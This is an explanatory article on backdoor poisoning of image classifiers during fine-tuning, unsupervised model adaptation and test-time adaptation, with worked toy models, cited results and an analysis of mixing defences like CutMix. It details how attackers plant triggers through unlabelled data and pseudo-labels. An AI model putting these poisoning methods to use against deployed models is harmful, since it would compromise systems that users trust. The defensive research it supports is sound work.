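# Defences against backdoor triggers during model fine-tuning and adaptation

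## What is a backdoor trigger, and how does it reach a model that is being adapted?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored model works about as well as any other on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger is present it gives an output that an attacker chose beforehand. In an image classifier, this output is called the target class. Many users adapt an existing model to their own images or texts instead of training one from scratch, so a backdoor can come from whoever made the starting model or whoever supplied the adaptation data. Defences try to break the link between the trigger and the target class without harming the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

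### Triggers and poisoned examples

Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning training data. In the standard demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied a random share of a set of handwritten digit images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed its label to a digit of their choice. They then trained an ordinary network on the original and altered images together. With the single-pixel trigger, error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a user who checks such a model on clean images finds nothing wrong. The network failed to give the attacker's digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The same method worked on US traffic signs. One backdoored network classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

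The patch is one of two triggers that serve as running examples here. The other is a faint overlay across the whole image, generally known as Blended. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a cartoon of Hello Kitty into photographs of faces by the formula

x' = (1 − a)x + a·t

where x is the photograph, t the trigger image and a the blend ratio, a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0.02 each pixel moves only 2% of the way towards the cartoon. The attacker can use a weak blend in the training data, where somebody might look, and a stronger one at test time. Chen and colleagues added 115 images with a = 0.02 to a training set of about 600,000. When they then tested with a = 0.2, the network took 83.00% of the triggered faces for the person the attacker had picked. With 1,154 poisoned images the figure was 99.92%. Accuracy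 on ordinary faces was 97.26% in the smaller attack, against 97.83% for a clean model.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, describe both patches and overlays with one formula by letting the trigger's opacity, *a*, differ from pixel to pixel. A patch has *a* = 1 inside a small square and *a* = 0 everywhere else, while an overlay has the same small *a* everywhere.

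The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. It was about 0.02% in the attack with 115 faces. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used rates from 0.1% to 10% in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences.

Both running examples use dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes labels. A cat with a patch in the corner is labelled "bird" in the training set, and anyone who looks at it can see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning the labels stay correct, because the attacker alters only images that really belong to the target class. Simply adding the patch to bird images mostly fails. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that even at 25% poisoning this method passed a 50% success rate for only one choice of target class. Their attack worked when they first distorted the target-class images slightly,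 which made the images hard for the network to recognise and the patch an easier cue. Even so, clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and succeed less often than dirty-label attacks, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

### Fine-tuning and model adaptation

In fine-tuning, the user has labelled examples of the new task. Training compares the model's prediction on each example with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. One experiment by Gu and colleagues uses a typical setup, in which the user downloads a classifier for US traffic signs, keeps its early layers, and retrains its last three on labelled photographs of Swedish signs.

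In model adaptation, which many papers call source-free domain adaptation, the user has the starting model and a set of unlabelled images, but no access to the original training data. The classes stay the same, but the new images look different from the training images, as when a model trained on product photographs must recognise the same objects in clip art. Because the new images have no labels, the training signal has to come from the model's own outputs.

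Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, introduced SHOT, a widely used method of this kind. Part of it rewards confident predictions, while keeping the predictions spread over all the classes so that they do not collapse into one. Confidence alone can harden a mistake, though. Liang and colleagues give the case of an image from class 2 for which the model puts 0.4 on class 1 and 0.3 on class 2: pushing the model towards certainty makes it certain of the wrong class. SHOT therefore also assigns each image a pseudo-label:

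1. For every class, it averages the internal features of all the images, weighting each image by the probability the model gives to that class. The result is the class's centroid.
2. It labels each image with the class of the nearest centroid.
3. It recomputes the centroids from these labels and assigns the labels once more.
4. It trains the feature-extracting part of the network on these labels, with the final classifying layer frozen.

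The labels are cleaner than the raw predictions because the centroids reflect how the new images cluster, but they are still guesses. On OfficeHome, a set of images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, Sheng, Liang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 59.0% before adaptation and 70.4% after SHOT (*Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, 2024). About four in ten of the first guesses were therefore wrong. Other methods use the model's outputs differently (NRC, for instance, pulls an image's prediction towards those of its neighbours) but depend on them just as much. This matters for security because a label from a trustworthy person can contradict a trigger, whereas a pseudo-label comes from the same model that may contain the backdoor.

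### The two entry routes

In one route, the provider trains a backdoor into the starting model, and adaptation fails to remove it. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored US network on clean Swedish traffic signs, it classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network adapted from a clean starting model classified 72.7% and 70.2% correctly. *AdaptGuard* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that backdoors can also survive model adaptation, where the user has only the model and unlabelled images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that need no training because they edit the weights of a published model directly. *BadBone* (2026) found that the backdoor also carried over when users adapted a model through visual prompts, which are learned patterns added to the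 input images.

The other route is poisoned adaptation data, where the starting model is sound and the attacker supplies some or all of the images. If the images are labelled, this is ordinary poisoning. Without labels, the attacker cannot mark a cat image containing the trigger patch as "bird", but Sheng and colleagues showed that a backdoor can still be planted. Their attacker never sees the starting model and does not know which adaptation method the user will run.

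| | Poisoned starting model | Poisoned adaptation data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's data | The original training data | Some or all of the adaptation data |
| Attacker's labels | Sets those of the original training data | Knows or guesses the true ones; in model adaptation, passes none on |
| Attacker's weights | Trains or edits the starting model | No access |
| Defender's data | Clean adaptation data, without the original training data | Adaptation data of unknown quality |
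| Defender's labels | In fine-tuning only | In fine-tuning only, and some may be false |
| Defender's weights | Full access, to a backdoored model | Full access, to a clean starting model |

### A toy classifier

A model much simpler than any real network makes it easier to see what a defence has to do. Let the score for the target class, "bird", be

s(x) = c(x) + w·m(x)

The content term c(x) measures how much the image looks like a bird. In the trigger term, m(x) is the amount of trigger in the image, which is 0 for a clean image, 1 for a full patch, and a for an overlay. The attacker wants training to raise the trigger weight w. The model answers "bird" whenever s(x) is higher than the score of every other class.

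Take a photograph of a cat with c(x) = 1 and a "cat" score of 5. In a clean model w = 0, and the answer is "cat" with or without a patch. With w = 6, the patched photograph scores 1 + 6 = 7 and becomes a bird, while the unpatched one still scores 1 and stays a cat. An overlay at a = 0.2 adds only 1.2 at this weight, which is too little. The attacker then needs w above 20, or a much stronger overlay at test time. (This leaves out the slight fading of the photograph under the overlay.)

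Real networks can resemble this picture. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20, which amounts to raising w, before fine-tuning on Swedish signs. This cut accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1% and on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

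In the toy example, under the usual training loss, an image labelled "bird" pushes w upwards in proportion to (1 − p)·m(x), where p is the probability the model currently gives to "bird". If w starts at 0 and "cat" is the only rival class, a patched cat falsely labelled "bird", with content scores of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "bird", gives a p of about 0.02 and a push of about 0.98. For a patched bird with those scores reversed, p is about 0.98 and the push is about 0.02, roughly 55 times weaker. This is why patching only birds achieved so little for Turner and colleagues, and why making the birds hard to recognise helped.

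Recent theory supports the general shape of the toy model. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives an explicit term for the trigger's contribution to the target class's lead over its rival. The term grows with the poisoning rate and with the square of the trigger's strength in a linear model, or the fourth power once the network learns its own features, so doubling the strength multiplies the term by 4 or by 16. However, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that attack success in linear classifiers peaks at a finite trigger strength, and experiments with a deep network showed the same pattern. The toy model has a similar limit because, if m(x) is very large in training, a small w already brings p close to 1, and the push on w shrinks towards zero.

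"Breaking the link" between trigger and target class can now mean three different things.

When the adaptation data may contain poison, the defender's task is stopping, which means keeping w from growing as the model trains on them. The defender tries to find the poisoned examples and reduce their influence, or changes the images so that the trigger no longer predicts the label.

When the starting model is suspect, the defender needs to erase the backdoor, which means lowering w after training has raised it. Clean images are not very effective for this because they have m(x) = 0, so in the toy model they do not change w at all. In a real network they may disturb it, because the same weights serve many purposes. Training on triggered images with their true labels lowers w directly, but the defender usually does not know the trigger. The defender can also cut out the part of the network that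 holds w, or train a fresh network that does not inherit it.

Hiding leaves w unchanged and lowers m(x) at test time. Li and colleagues flipped each test image left to right before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this cut the patch attack's success rate from 100% to 1.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 91.0%. Flipping did not help against the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, which succeeded 95.6% of the time before and 95.7% after. A likely reason is that Turner and colleagues designed a version of their trigger with a mirrored copy in every corner, which looks the same after a flip. Shrinking the image and padding its edges cut that attack's success rate to 3.7% but lowered clean accuracy by about four points. In every case the backdoor was still in the weights, so any trigger that survives the transformation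 could still activate it.

Benchmarks usually sort defences by when they act. Wu and colleagues distinguish defences that act before training, during training, after training and at inference. The first two groups correspond roughly to stopping, the third to erasing and the fourth to hiding. Most research has gone into erasing. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and put nearly 60% of them in the post-training group.

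### Measuring an attack and a defence

Nearly every experiment measures clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered test images that the model puts in the target class.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes, and the target class is "bird". The backdoored model classifies 920 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The tester then adds the patch to the 900 images that do not show birds, and the model classifies 810 of them as birds. The attack success rate (ASR) is 810/900, or 90%.

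The 100 real birds must be left out of this count because "bird" is the right answer for them with or without the patch. Including them barely changes the ASR while the attack is working, but it inflates the ASR after a good defence. If a defence cuts the 810 false birds to 9, the ASR is 1%. If the tester had also patched the real birds, and the model still recognised 98 of them, the count would be 107 out of 1,000 and the reported ASR would be 10.7%, nearly all of it correct answers. The error shrinks with more classes, and would be very small for the 1,283 people in the face data of Chen and colleagues. Turner and colleagues and Li and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class in their formulas, but the definitions in the surveys by Abad and colleagues and Abbasi and colleagues do not mention this exclusion.

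Even when the ASR is counted correctly, a model without a backdoor can score above zero because some of its ordinary mistakes land in the target class. In one *BadBone* experiment, the attack reached an ASR of 97.64%, which was 80.62 points above the baseline of about 17%. The adapted model in that experiment classified only 54.16% of clean images correctly, so it made many ordinary mistakes. The ASR also falls when a model labels a triggered cat image as a dog instead of the target class, bird, although the label is still wrong. For that reason, Sheng and colleagues also measured *AdaptGuard*'s accuracy on triggered images.

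## How can data without labels plant a backdoor?

In model adaptation, the attacker cannot label a patched cat image as "bird" because the data has no labels. Patching cat images would even backfire, because the starting model would classify most of them as cats, and training on those predictions would teach it to ignore the patch.

The attacker therefore adds the patch to real images of birds. The starting model recognises many of them and gives them the pseudo-label "bird", and adaptation trains on that label. Since no other images carry the patch, it becomes a reliable sign of "bird". Defences that mix images, such as CutMix, are meant to disrupt this association.

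It is surprising that unlabelled data can plant a backdoor. Turner and colleagues had very little success when they added a trigger patch to images of birds in ordinary training, where every image had a correct label. Much of the difference probably comes from how adaptation methods train the model.

### Self-training in SHOT

The loss that Liang and colleagues minimise in SHOT has three parts:

L = L_ent + L_div + β·L_pseudo

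L_ent, which rewards confidence, is the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p_k log p_k, averaged over all images, where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. L_div, which keeps the predictions spread over the classes, is Σ q_k log q_k, where q_k is the average of p_k over all images. Minimising these two terms together is called information maximisation. L_pseudo is the usual classification loss with pseudo-labels in place of true labels, and β sets its weight.

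The toy classifier shows what this loss does to a patched bird. Let "cat" be the only rival class, z the lead of the "bird" score over the "cat" score, and p the probability of "bird". Differentiating L_pseudo and L_ent gives two pushes on the trigger weight w:

- from the pseudo-label "bird": β·(1 − p)·m(x)
- from the entropy: z·p·(1 − p)·m(x)

The pseudo-label push has the same form as the push from a human label. The entropy push needs no label. It raises w when the model already predicts "bird" and lowers w when it predicts "cat".

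Both pushes are weak for a bird that the model recognises easily. With a full patch, β = 1 and a lead of 4, p is 0.98 and the pushes are about 0.02 and 0.07. For a clip-art bird that the model barely recognises, with a lead of 0.4, p is 0.60 and the pushes are 0.40 and 0.10, so the pseudo-label push is about 22 times stronger. Turner and colleagues had to distort their birds to make them this hard to recognise. In adaptation, the change of style may make such distortion unnecessary, since it already makes many images hard to recognise.

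The attacker cannot add the trigger to images at random, because the pushes on w would differ in sign and, with many classes, largely cancel out. For example, a patched image of a cat that the model classifies as a cat pushes w down.

The trigger can change the pseudo-labels too, because SHOT assigns them by the nearest class centroid. For example, two features could describe each image, a content feature that runs from −1 (cat) to 1 (bird) and a trigger feature that is 0 or 1. If all the birds carry the trigger, the cat centroid lies near (−1, 0) and the bird centroid near (1, 1). If a bird with the trigger looks slightly more like a cat, at (−0.2, 1), its cosine similarity is 0.55 to the bird centroid and 0.20 to the cat centroid, so SHOT labels it "bird". If no images carried the trigger, SHOT would label the same bird "cat". The trigger therefore corrects the label, and the model trains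 on one more example that pairs the trigger with "bird".

A patched cat at (−1, 1) is still closer to the cats at this stage, with a similarity of 0.71 to the cat centroid and 0 to the other. Training has to increase the trigger's influence before the attack works on such images. The example also assumes that the starting model has a feature that responds to the trigger, because a pattern that doesn't change an image's features cannot move the image towards any centroid.

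### Agreement among neighbours in NRC

NRC has no centroids. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, started from the observation that images of one class still tend to cluster in the starting model's features, even when the classifier mislabels them. Their method works as follows:

1. It stores the features and the current prediction of every adaptation image.
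2. For each image, it finds the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.
3. It gives a neighbour a weight of 1 if the two images are among each other's nearest neighbours, and 0.1 otherwise.
4. It adds the neighbours of those neighbours, also at 0.1, and counts an image again each time it turns up.
5. It trains the model to bring the image's prediction into line with the weighted predictions of all these neighbours.

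The agreement between two predictions is their dot product. Suppose a neighbour's prediction is 0.9 "bird" and 0.1 "cat", and the image's own is 0.6 and 0.4. Their agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. It would rise to 0.9 if the image's own prediction became certain of "bird", so training moves that prediction towards "bird". Another term gives some weight to the image's own stored prediction, which limits the harm from bad neighbours. A diversity term keeps the predictions spread over the classes, as in SHOT.

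Neighbours are a useful but imperfect guide to a sample's label. In one OfficeHome task, Yang and colleagues found that about 75% of nearest neighbours had the correct label. They introduced the weights because mutual neighbours had the correct label more often than one-sided ones.

An attacker can use a trigger to exploit this weighting. Adding the same overlay to two photographs makes their features more similar, whatever else they show, so they are more likely to become mutual neighbours at full weight. If the overlay appears only on birds, the predictions for most of these neighbours favour "bird". Counting repeated neighbours adds to the effect, because images in a tight group appear repeatedly in each other's neighbour lists. Yang and colleagues kept the repeats because they reasoned that tightly grouped images probably belong together, but that assumption is unsafe when an attacker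 has created the group.

### The attack on model adaptation

In the study that introduced the DiffAdapt defence, Sheng and colleagues tested whether such an attack works in practice. In their experiments, the attacker supplies the adaptation data and removes its labels before releasing it. Unsupervised training is poor at implanting entirely new features, so they chose triggers that a pretrained model was likely to detect already.

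One trigger was the Hello Kitty overlay from the Blended attack, and the other was a perturbation, a patch of computed noise. To make the perturbation, the attacker trained a separate model on the labelled version of the adaptation data and searched for a single pattern that made this model assign most images to the target class. The pattern covered 100 × 100 or 120 × 120 pixels.

The experiments used two ways of selecting images to poison. An attacker who knows the true labels puts the trigger on every target-class image in the training data and on no others. An attacker without labels uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, to identify target-class images. This attacker can also poison images that CLIP places in another class but gives a fairly high probability of belonging to the target class.

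Sheng and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a common image network, on three benchmarks: Office (31 classes), OfficeHome (65) and miniDomainNet (40). They adapted the model on 80% of the images and measured clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) on the remaining 20%. The table gives their averages, in per cent, for poison selected by true label. The accuracy columns compare models adapted on clean data with models adapted on poisoned data.

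| Benchmark | Trigger | ASR, SHOT | ASR, NRC | Clean accuracy, SHOT | Clean accuracy, NRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Blended | 47.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 → 85.4 | 87.0 → 86.1 |
| Office | Perturbation | 81.6 | 57.6 | 85.7 → 85.0 | 87.0 → 86.3 |
| OfficeHome | Blended | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.4 → 70.2 | 69.6 → 69.4 |
| OfficeHome | Perturbation | 75.8 | 48.6 | 70.4 → 70.7 | 69.6 → 69.4 |
| miniDomainNet | Blended | 45.2 | 50.3 | 79.8 → 78.8 | 80.7 → 80.4 |
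| miniDomainNet | Perturbation | 77.5 | 51.4 | 79.8 → 78.5 | 80.7 → 80.2 |

With the Blended trigger on OfficeHome, the model classified more than four in five triggered images as the target class, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The largest drop in the table is 1.3 points, which a user would hardly notice. On all three benchmarks, the overlay worked better against NRC and the perturbation worked better against SHOT, so neither adaptation method is safer overall.

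The attack also worked on other networks. With the Blended trigger and SHOT on OfficeHome, the ASR ranged from 48.4% for a vision transformer to 87.9% for ResNet-101, a deeper version of the main network.

Choosing images with CLIP did not weaken the attack. With the perturbation trigger and SHOT on OfficeHome, the ASR was 90.7%, against 75.8% for selection by true label. One possible reason is that the CLIP method can poison more images. Another is that some of the extra images only half resemble the target class, and in the toy model such images have the strongest effect, provided their pseudo-label is the target class. The published comparison does not separate these explanations.

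The perturbation results need some caution, because such a pattern can fool a model that has no backdoor. Sheng and colleagues expected this effect to be limited, since their pattern came from a model with a different architecture, but they report no ASR for a model adapted on clean data in their main results. The effect was very large for BLTO, a learned trigger that Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) examined in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*. BLTO reached about 99% ASR on CIFAR-10, but it also reached 80% to 90% on models that had never trained on poisoned data. The Hello Kitty results are easier to interpret, because nobody optimised that image to resemble the target class.

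The attack assumes that the attacker controls much of the data. In most of their experiments, Sheng and colleagues let the attacker control the whole unlabelled dataset. In OfficeHome, the attacker altered every training image of the target class, which made up only about 2.5% of the dataset. When they lowered the poisoning rate, the ASR fell and clean accuracy stayed almost the same. In the toy model, this may be because clean birds from other contributors, which have m(x) = 0 and do not lower w, still help the model to recognise birds by their content. This raises p on the patched birds and weakens the push on w. The threat is therefore most realistic when one supplier provides the whole dataset, or at least everything in one class.

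Sheng and colleagues also used a single target class per benchmark, the first in alphabetical order. Experiments on self-supervised learning suggest that the choice of target class can matter a great deal.

### Lasting triggers in other training without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a feature extractor on unlabelled images, and a user later adds a small classifier trained on labelled images. Contrastive learning, a common form, takes two random crops of the same image, often with altered colours, and trains the network to give them similar features. Many versions also push the features of different images apart.

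In the simplest attack, the attacker pastes a patch onto some images of the target class so that training associates the patch with that class. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) tested this attack on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 0.5% of the images poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 38.8% over ten target classes, but it was 63.9% for "rottweiler" and 9.3% for "pickup truck".

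Chen, Gui and colleagues built a stronger attack, Noisy Alignment, that exploits the random crops. Each poisoned image consists of two squares, side by side or one above the other. One shows the target class, such as a dog, and the other shows something unrelated, such as a panda, with the trigger added. When one crop falls on the dog and the other on the panda with the trigger, contrastive learning trains the network to give both crops the same features. The attacker cannot choose the crops, so the researchers worked out which layout makes this pairing most likely. The two squares should be the same size with no gap between them, and the trigger should be at the centre of its square.

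The unrelated picture has a purpose. Let u be the feature vector of the dog, scaled to length 1, and v that of the triggered panda. Split v into a part of length α along u and a remainder r at right angles to it. For positive α, the similarity between the two is

cos(u, v) = α / √(α² + |r|²)

It can rise because α grows or r shrinks. Patching only dogs teaches the network to associate the patch with dogs, which raises α, but a patched panda still has many panda features in r. The composite images also train the network to discard these features when the patch is present, which shrinks r.

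With about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 64.8% to 97.1% across four contrastive methods, compared with 33.9% to 70.2% for the simple patch attack. To test whether Noisy Alignment relied on random crops, Chen, Gui and colleagues trained without them, and the ASR fell from 82.3% to 0.9%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 36.1%, so leaving out the crops is not a practical defence.

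They also trained ordinary supervised models on the data from the simple patch attack, with correct labels. The ASR was 24.8% on ImageNet-100, lower than for any of the four methods without labels. On CIFAR-10 it was 80.9%, higher than the 40.1% to 69.2% for those methods. Training without labels therefore does not reliably protect against the attack.

These attacks are less reliable than their best results suggest. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeated six of them under the same conditions. Several had low success rates or depended heavily on the dataset, and two required the attacker to know what the feature extractor would later be used for. Noisy Alignment and BLTO carried over best to new datasets and training methods. Dai and colleagues also found that triggered images clustered tightly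 in feature space whatever they originally showed, and NRC would reinforce this kind of cluster.

Deep clustering uses no labels at any stage, because the network itself sorts the images into groups. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attacked a method that combines contrastive learning with a loss that keeps two versions of an image in the same cluster. They argue that the contrastive part first draws triggered images together and the clustering part then assigns them to the same group. Their attack made clustering much less accurate on triggered images, though the size of the drop varied between datasets.

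Unlike Sheng and colleagues, they checked whether their triggers affected a clean model. On ImageNet-10, a ten-class set, accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 89.0%. However, the attack needed more poisoned data, at rates of 5% to 20%. They also used the true classes to choose each image's trigger, although the attacker in the threat model has no labels.

Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It is closer to SHOT because the model often assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled images. Sheng and colleagues cite an attack on this kind of learning by Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023), who added a repeated pattern of dots to unlabelled images. The labelled images help the model learn the classes, but in the toy model they do nothing against the trigger if none of them contains it.

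In all these cases the trigger remains in the weights after training. Anyone who later adds it to an image can set off the backdoor, even if the attacker is no longer involved.

### Steering a model that adapts to live inputs

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it is classifying. TENT, a widely used method, adjusts a small set of weights after each batch to make the model's predictions more confident. Sheng and colleagues expected backdoors to be harder to plant here, because popular online methods change the model only slightly.

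An attacker can still influence the predictions without planting anything. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each internal signal h by its mean μ and variance σ² over the batch:

h' = (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a victim's image gives h = 2 in a batch with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The rescaled signal is about 1. If an attacker's images raise the mean to 3 and leave the variance unchanged, the rescaled signal becomes about −1, although the victim's image and all the learned weights are the same as before.

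In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) combined this weakness with a trigger. Their attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method, and submits slightly altered images to a service that other people also use. These images shift the shared statistics so that the model assigns other people's images to the target class if they contain the trigger, and classifies the rest roughly as normal. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and similar damage, the ASR was between 79% and 96% across five adaptation methods and two triggers, compared with about 3% without the attack.

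This attack resembles a backdoor but works only while the attacker's images share a batch with the victim's. In the main experiments, the attacker's images made up half of each batch. When their share varied at random between 10% and 50%, the average ASR was about 60%, and when it was mostly near 10%, the ASR was about 38%. Nguyen and Nguyen designed the altered images using the original model, before any update, so the attack does not depend on a learned link between trigger and target class. The updates may still contribute, since a method that averages the weights over time cut the ASR to about 13%, although randomly cropping, flipping and blurring the attacker's images brought it back to about 41%. They did not test whether the trigger still works once the attacker has left.

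Other attacks on test-time adaptation do lasting damage without any trigger. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) studied a federated system, in which many devices adapt a shared model to their own data and send their updates to a central server. One compromised device adapts on poisoned images, the server merges its update with the rest, and every device receives the result. Accuracy then falls on all kinds of input, even for honest users.

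## Does mixing training images break the link?

A user who cannot tell which training images carry a trigger can alter every image. Mixing images is an easy way to do this, since it needs no trusted data and many people already do it to improve accuracy. Its effect on a backdoor depends largely on whether the label changes along with the trigger.

### Four ways to alter a training image

Mixup takes two training images, x₁ and x₂, with labels y₁ and y₂. It draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and averages both the images and the labels:

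x' = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y' = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

An image of a bird mixed with an image of a cat at λ = 0.7 looks like a double exposure, and its label is 70% "bird" and 30% "cat".

CutMix replaces a rectangle in one image with the same rectangle from the other:

x' = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

y' = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The mask M is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The rectangle's sides are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, and its centre is a random point. If the rectangle extends beyond the edge of the image, the part outside is cut off, and the usual implementations then recalculate λ from the remaining area.

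Cutout blacks out the rectangle and keeps the label:

x' = M ⊙ x₁, y' = y₁

MaxUp can use any of these. It makes several altered versions of each image and trains only on the one with the highest loss. This minimises the average of max_j L(x'_j, θ), where θ is the network's weights and j numbers the versions.

### Why a patch survives mixup

Suppose every bird in the training set carries the patch and no other image does. If mixup combines a patched bird with a cat at λ = 0.7, the patch appears at 70% of its strength and the label is 70% "bird". In the notation of the toy classifier, m(x') always equals the "bird" share of the label. A network could therefore predict that share perfectly from the patch alone. The bird is an equally reliable cue, but it is harder to learn, and mixup does not favour it over the patch.

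CutMix mixes the two images' labels in proportion to the area of the pasted rectangle, but a small trigger patch usually falls entirely inside or outside that rectangle.

When λ = 0.5, the rectangle pasted into a 32×32 image measures 32 × √0.5 ≈ 22.6 pixels on each side, so it extends 11.3 pixels from its centre in each direction. A 4×4 patch in the bottom right corner begins at pixel 28. Horizontally, the rectangle covers the patch's full width if its centre lies beyond pixel 20.7, with probability 11.3/32 ≈ 0.354. It covers at least part of the width if its centre lies beyond pixel 16.7, with probability 15.3/32 ≈ 0.479. The vertical probabilities are the same. A cat rectangle pasted into a patched bird therefore covers the patch completely with probability 0.354² ≈ 12.5%, misses it with probability 1 − 0.479² ≈ 77.1%, and covers part of it in the other 10.4% of cases.

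The bird can also supply the rectangle. The same odds then decide whether the patch comes along.

| Mixture at λ = 0.5 | Whole patch visible | Part visible | No patch visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat rectangle in a patched bird | 77.1% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Patched-bird rectangle in a cat | 12.5% | 10.4% | 77.1% |
| Both, equally often | 44.8% | 10.4% | 44.8% |

Nearly half of these mixtures show no patch, although their labels are partly "bird". The "bird" share of the label averages about 61% when the whole patch is visible and 39% when none of it is, allowing for rectangles that overhang the edge. Under mixup, an image with no patch would always have a "bird" share of zero. With CutMix, a network that relies on the patch makes large errors, which it can reduce by learning what birds look like.

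The position of the patch also matters. If the patch were in the middle of the image, the rectangle would cover it completely 34% of the time, cover part of it 35% of the time and miss it 31% of the time.

The toy model predicts that CutMix will be less effective against the Hello Kitty overlay, which covers the whole image, than against a patch. When a rectangle replaces half of an overlaid bird image, it removes half of the overlay and half of the "bird" label, so the two shrink together, much as they do under mixup.

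### Tests with a poisoned class

In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10. They added a 4×4 patch to training images of one class, the target, and left the labels correct. They measured how often the patch made the network classify images of another class as the target class. Largely the same group repeated the experiment a few months later in *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), which extended the earlier paper. The table gives attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, in per cent.

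| Target-class images patched | Training | ASR, 2020 | Clean accuracy, 2020 | ASR, 2021 | Clean accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No defence | 100 | 85 | 98.3 | 85.0 |
| All | Mixup | 100 | 85 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| All | CutMix | 36 | 94 | 14.1 | 94.2 |
| 10% | No defence | 57 | 94 | 45.6 | 94.3 |
| 10% | Mixup | 42 | 95 | 23.9 | 94.4 |
| 10% | CutMix | 23 | 95 | 7.0 | 95.1 |

When every image in the class carried the patch, mixup had no effect and CutMix helped a great deal, as the toy model suggests. Mixup helped when only a tenth of the images did. In that case the network has to learn to recognise unpatched images of the class anyway.

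CutMix also raised clean accuracy by nine points. The undefended network had learned to identify the target class by its patch, so it failed on ordinary test images of that class, which make up a tenth of the test set. A careful user might well notice such a loss. The attacks on model adaptation described earlier are harder to notice, because the starting model can already recognise the classes and clean accuracy hardly changes. Both CutMix experiments trained networks from scratch on labelled images, so they are only indirect evidence about adaptation.

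The gap between 36% and 14.1% has several possible causes. The 2020 figures average four runs, so a single run could shift the result by as much as 25 points. The 2021 figures average 20 runs with different pairs of classes. The later experiment also put the patch at a random position in each image, while the earlier paper does not give the position. CutMix cuts into a patch near the middle more often than one in a corner, which may have helped the defence. The published set-ups do not show which cause explains the gap, but the 2021 figure is more reliable because it averages more runs.

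In 2021 Borgnia and colleagues also compared mixing with two filters that use the network's internal features to detect poisoned images. With 10% of the class patched, the filters left the ASR at 48.3% and 44.0%, close to the 45.6% measured with no defence. Against the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, mixup reduced the ASR from 65% to 25%, and CutMix reduced it to 15%. Neither paper tested an overlay.

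### What the privacy guarantee covers

The name *DP-InstaHide* refers to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the result. A random procedure A has this property at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D' that differ in one example, and any set U of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ U] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D') ∈ U]

A small ε means that one example makes little difference, whether it is private or poisoned.

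The DP-InstaHide method averages k images with equal weights and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale σ. For suitably scaled data, Borgnia and colleagues proved that producing T such images satisfies the definition with

ε ≤ T/(kσ)

Averaging more images or adding more noise strengthens the guarantee. The guarantee does not cover CutMix, or mixup without noise, so the fall to 14.1% is purely an experimental result.

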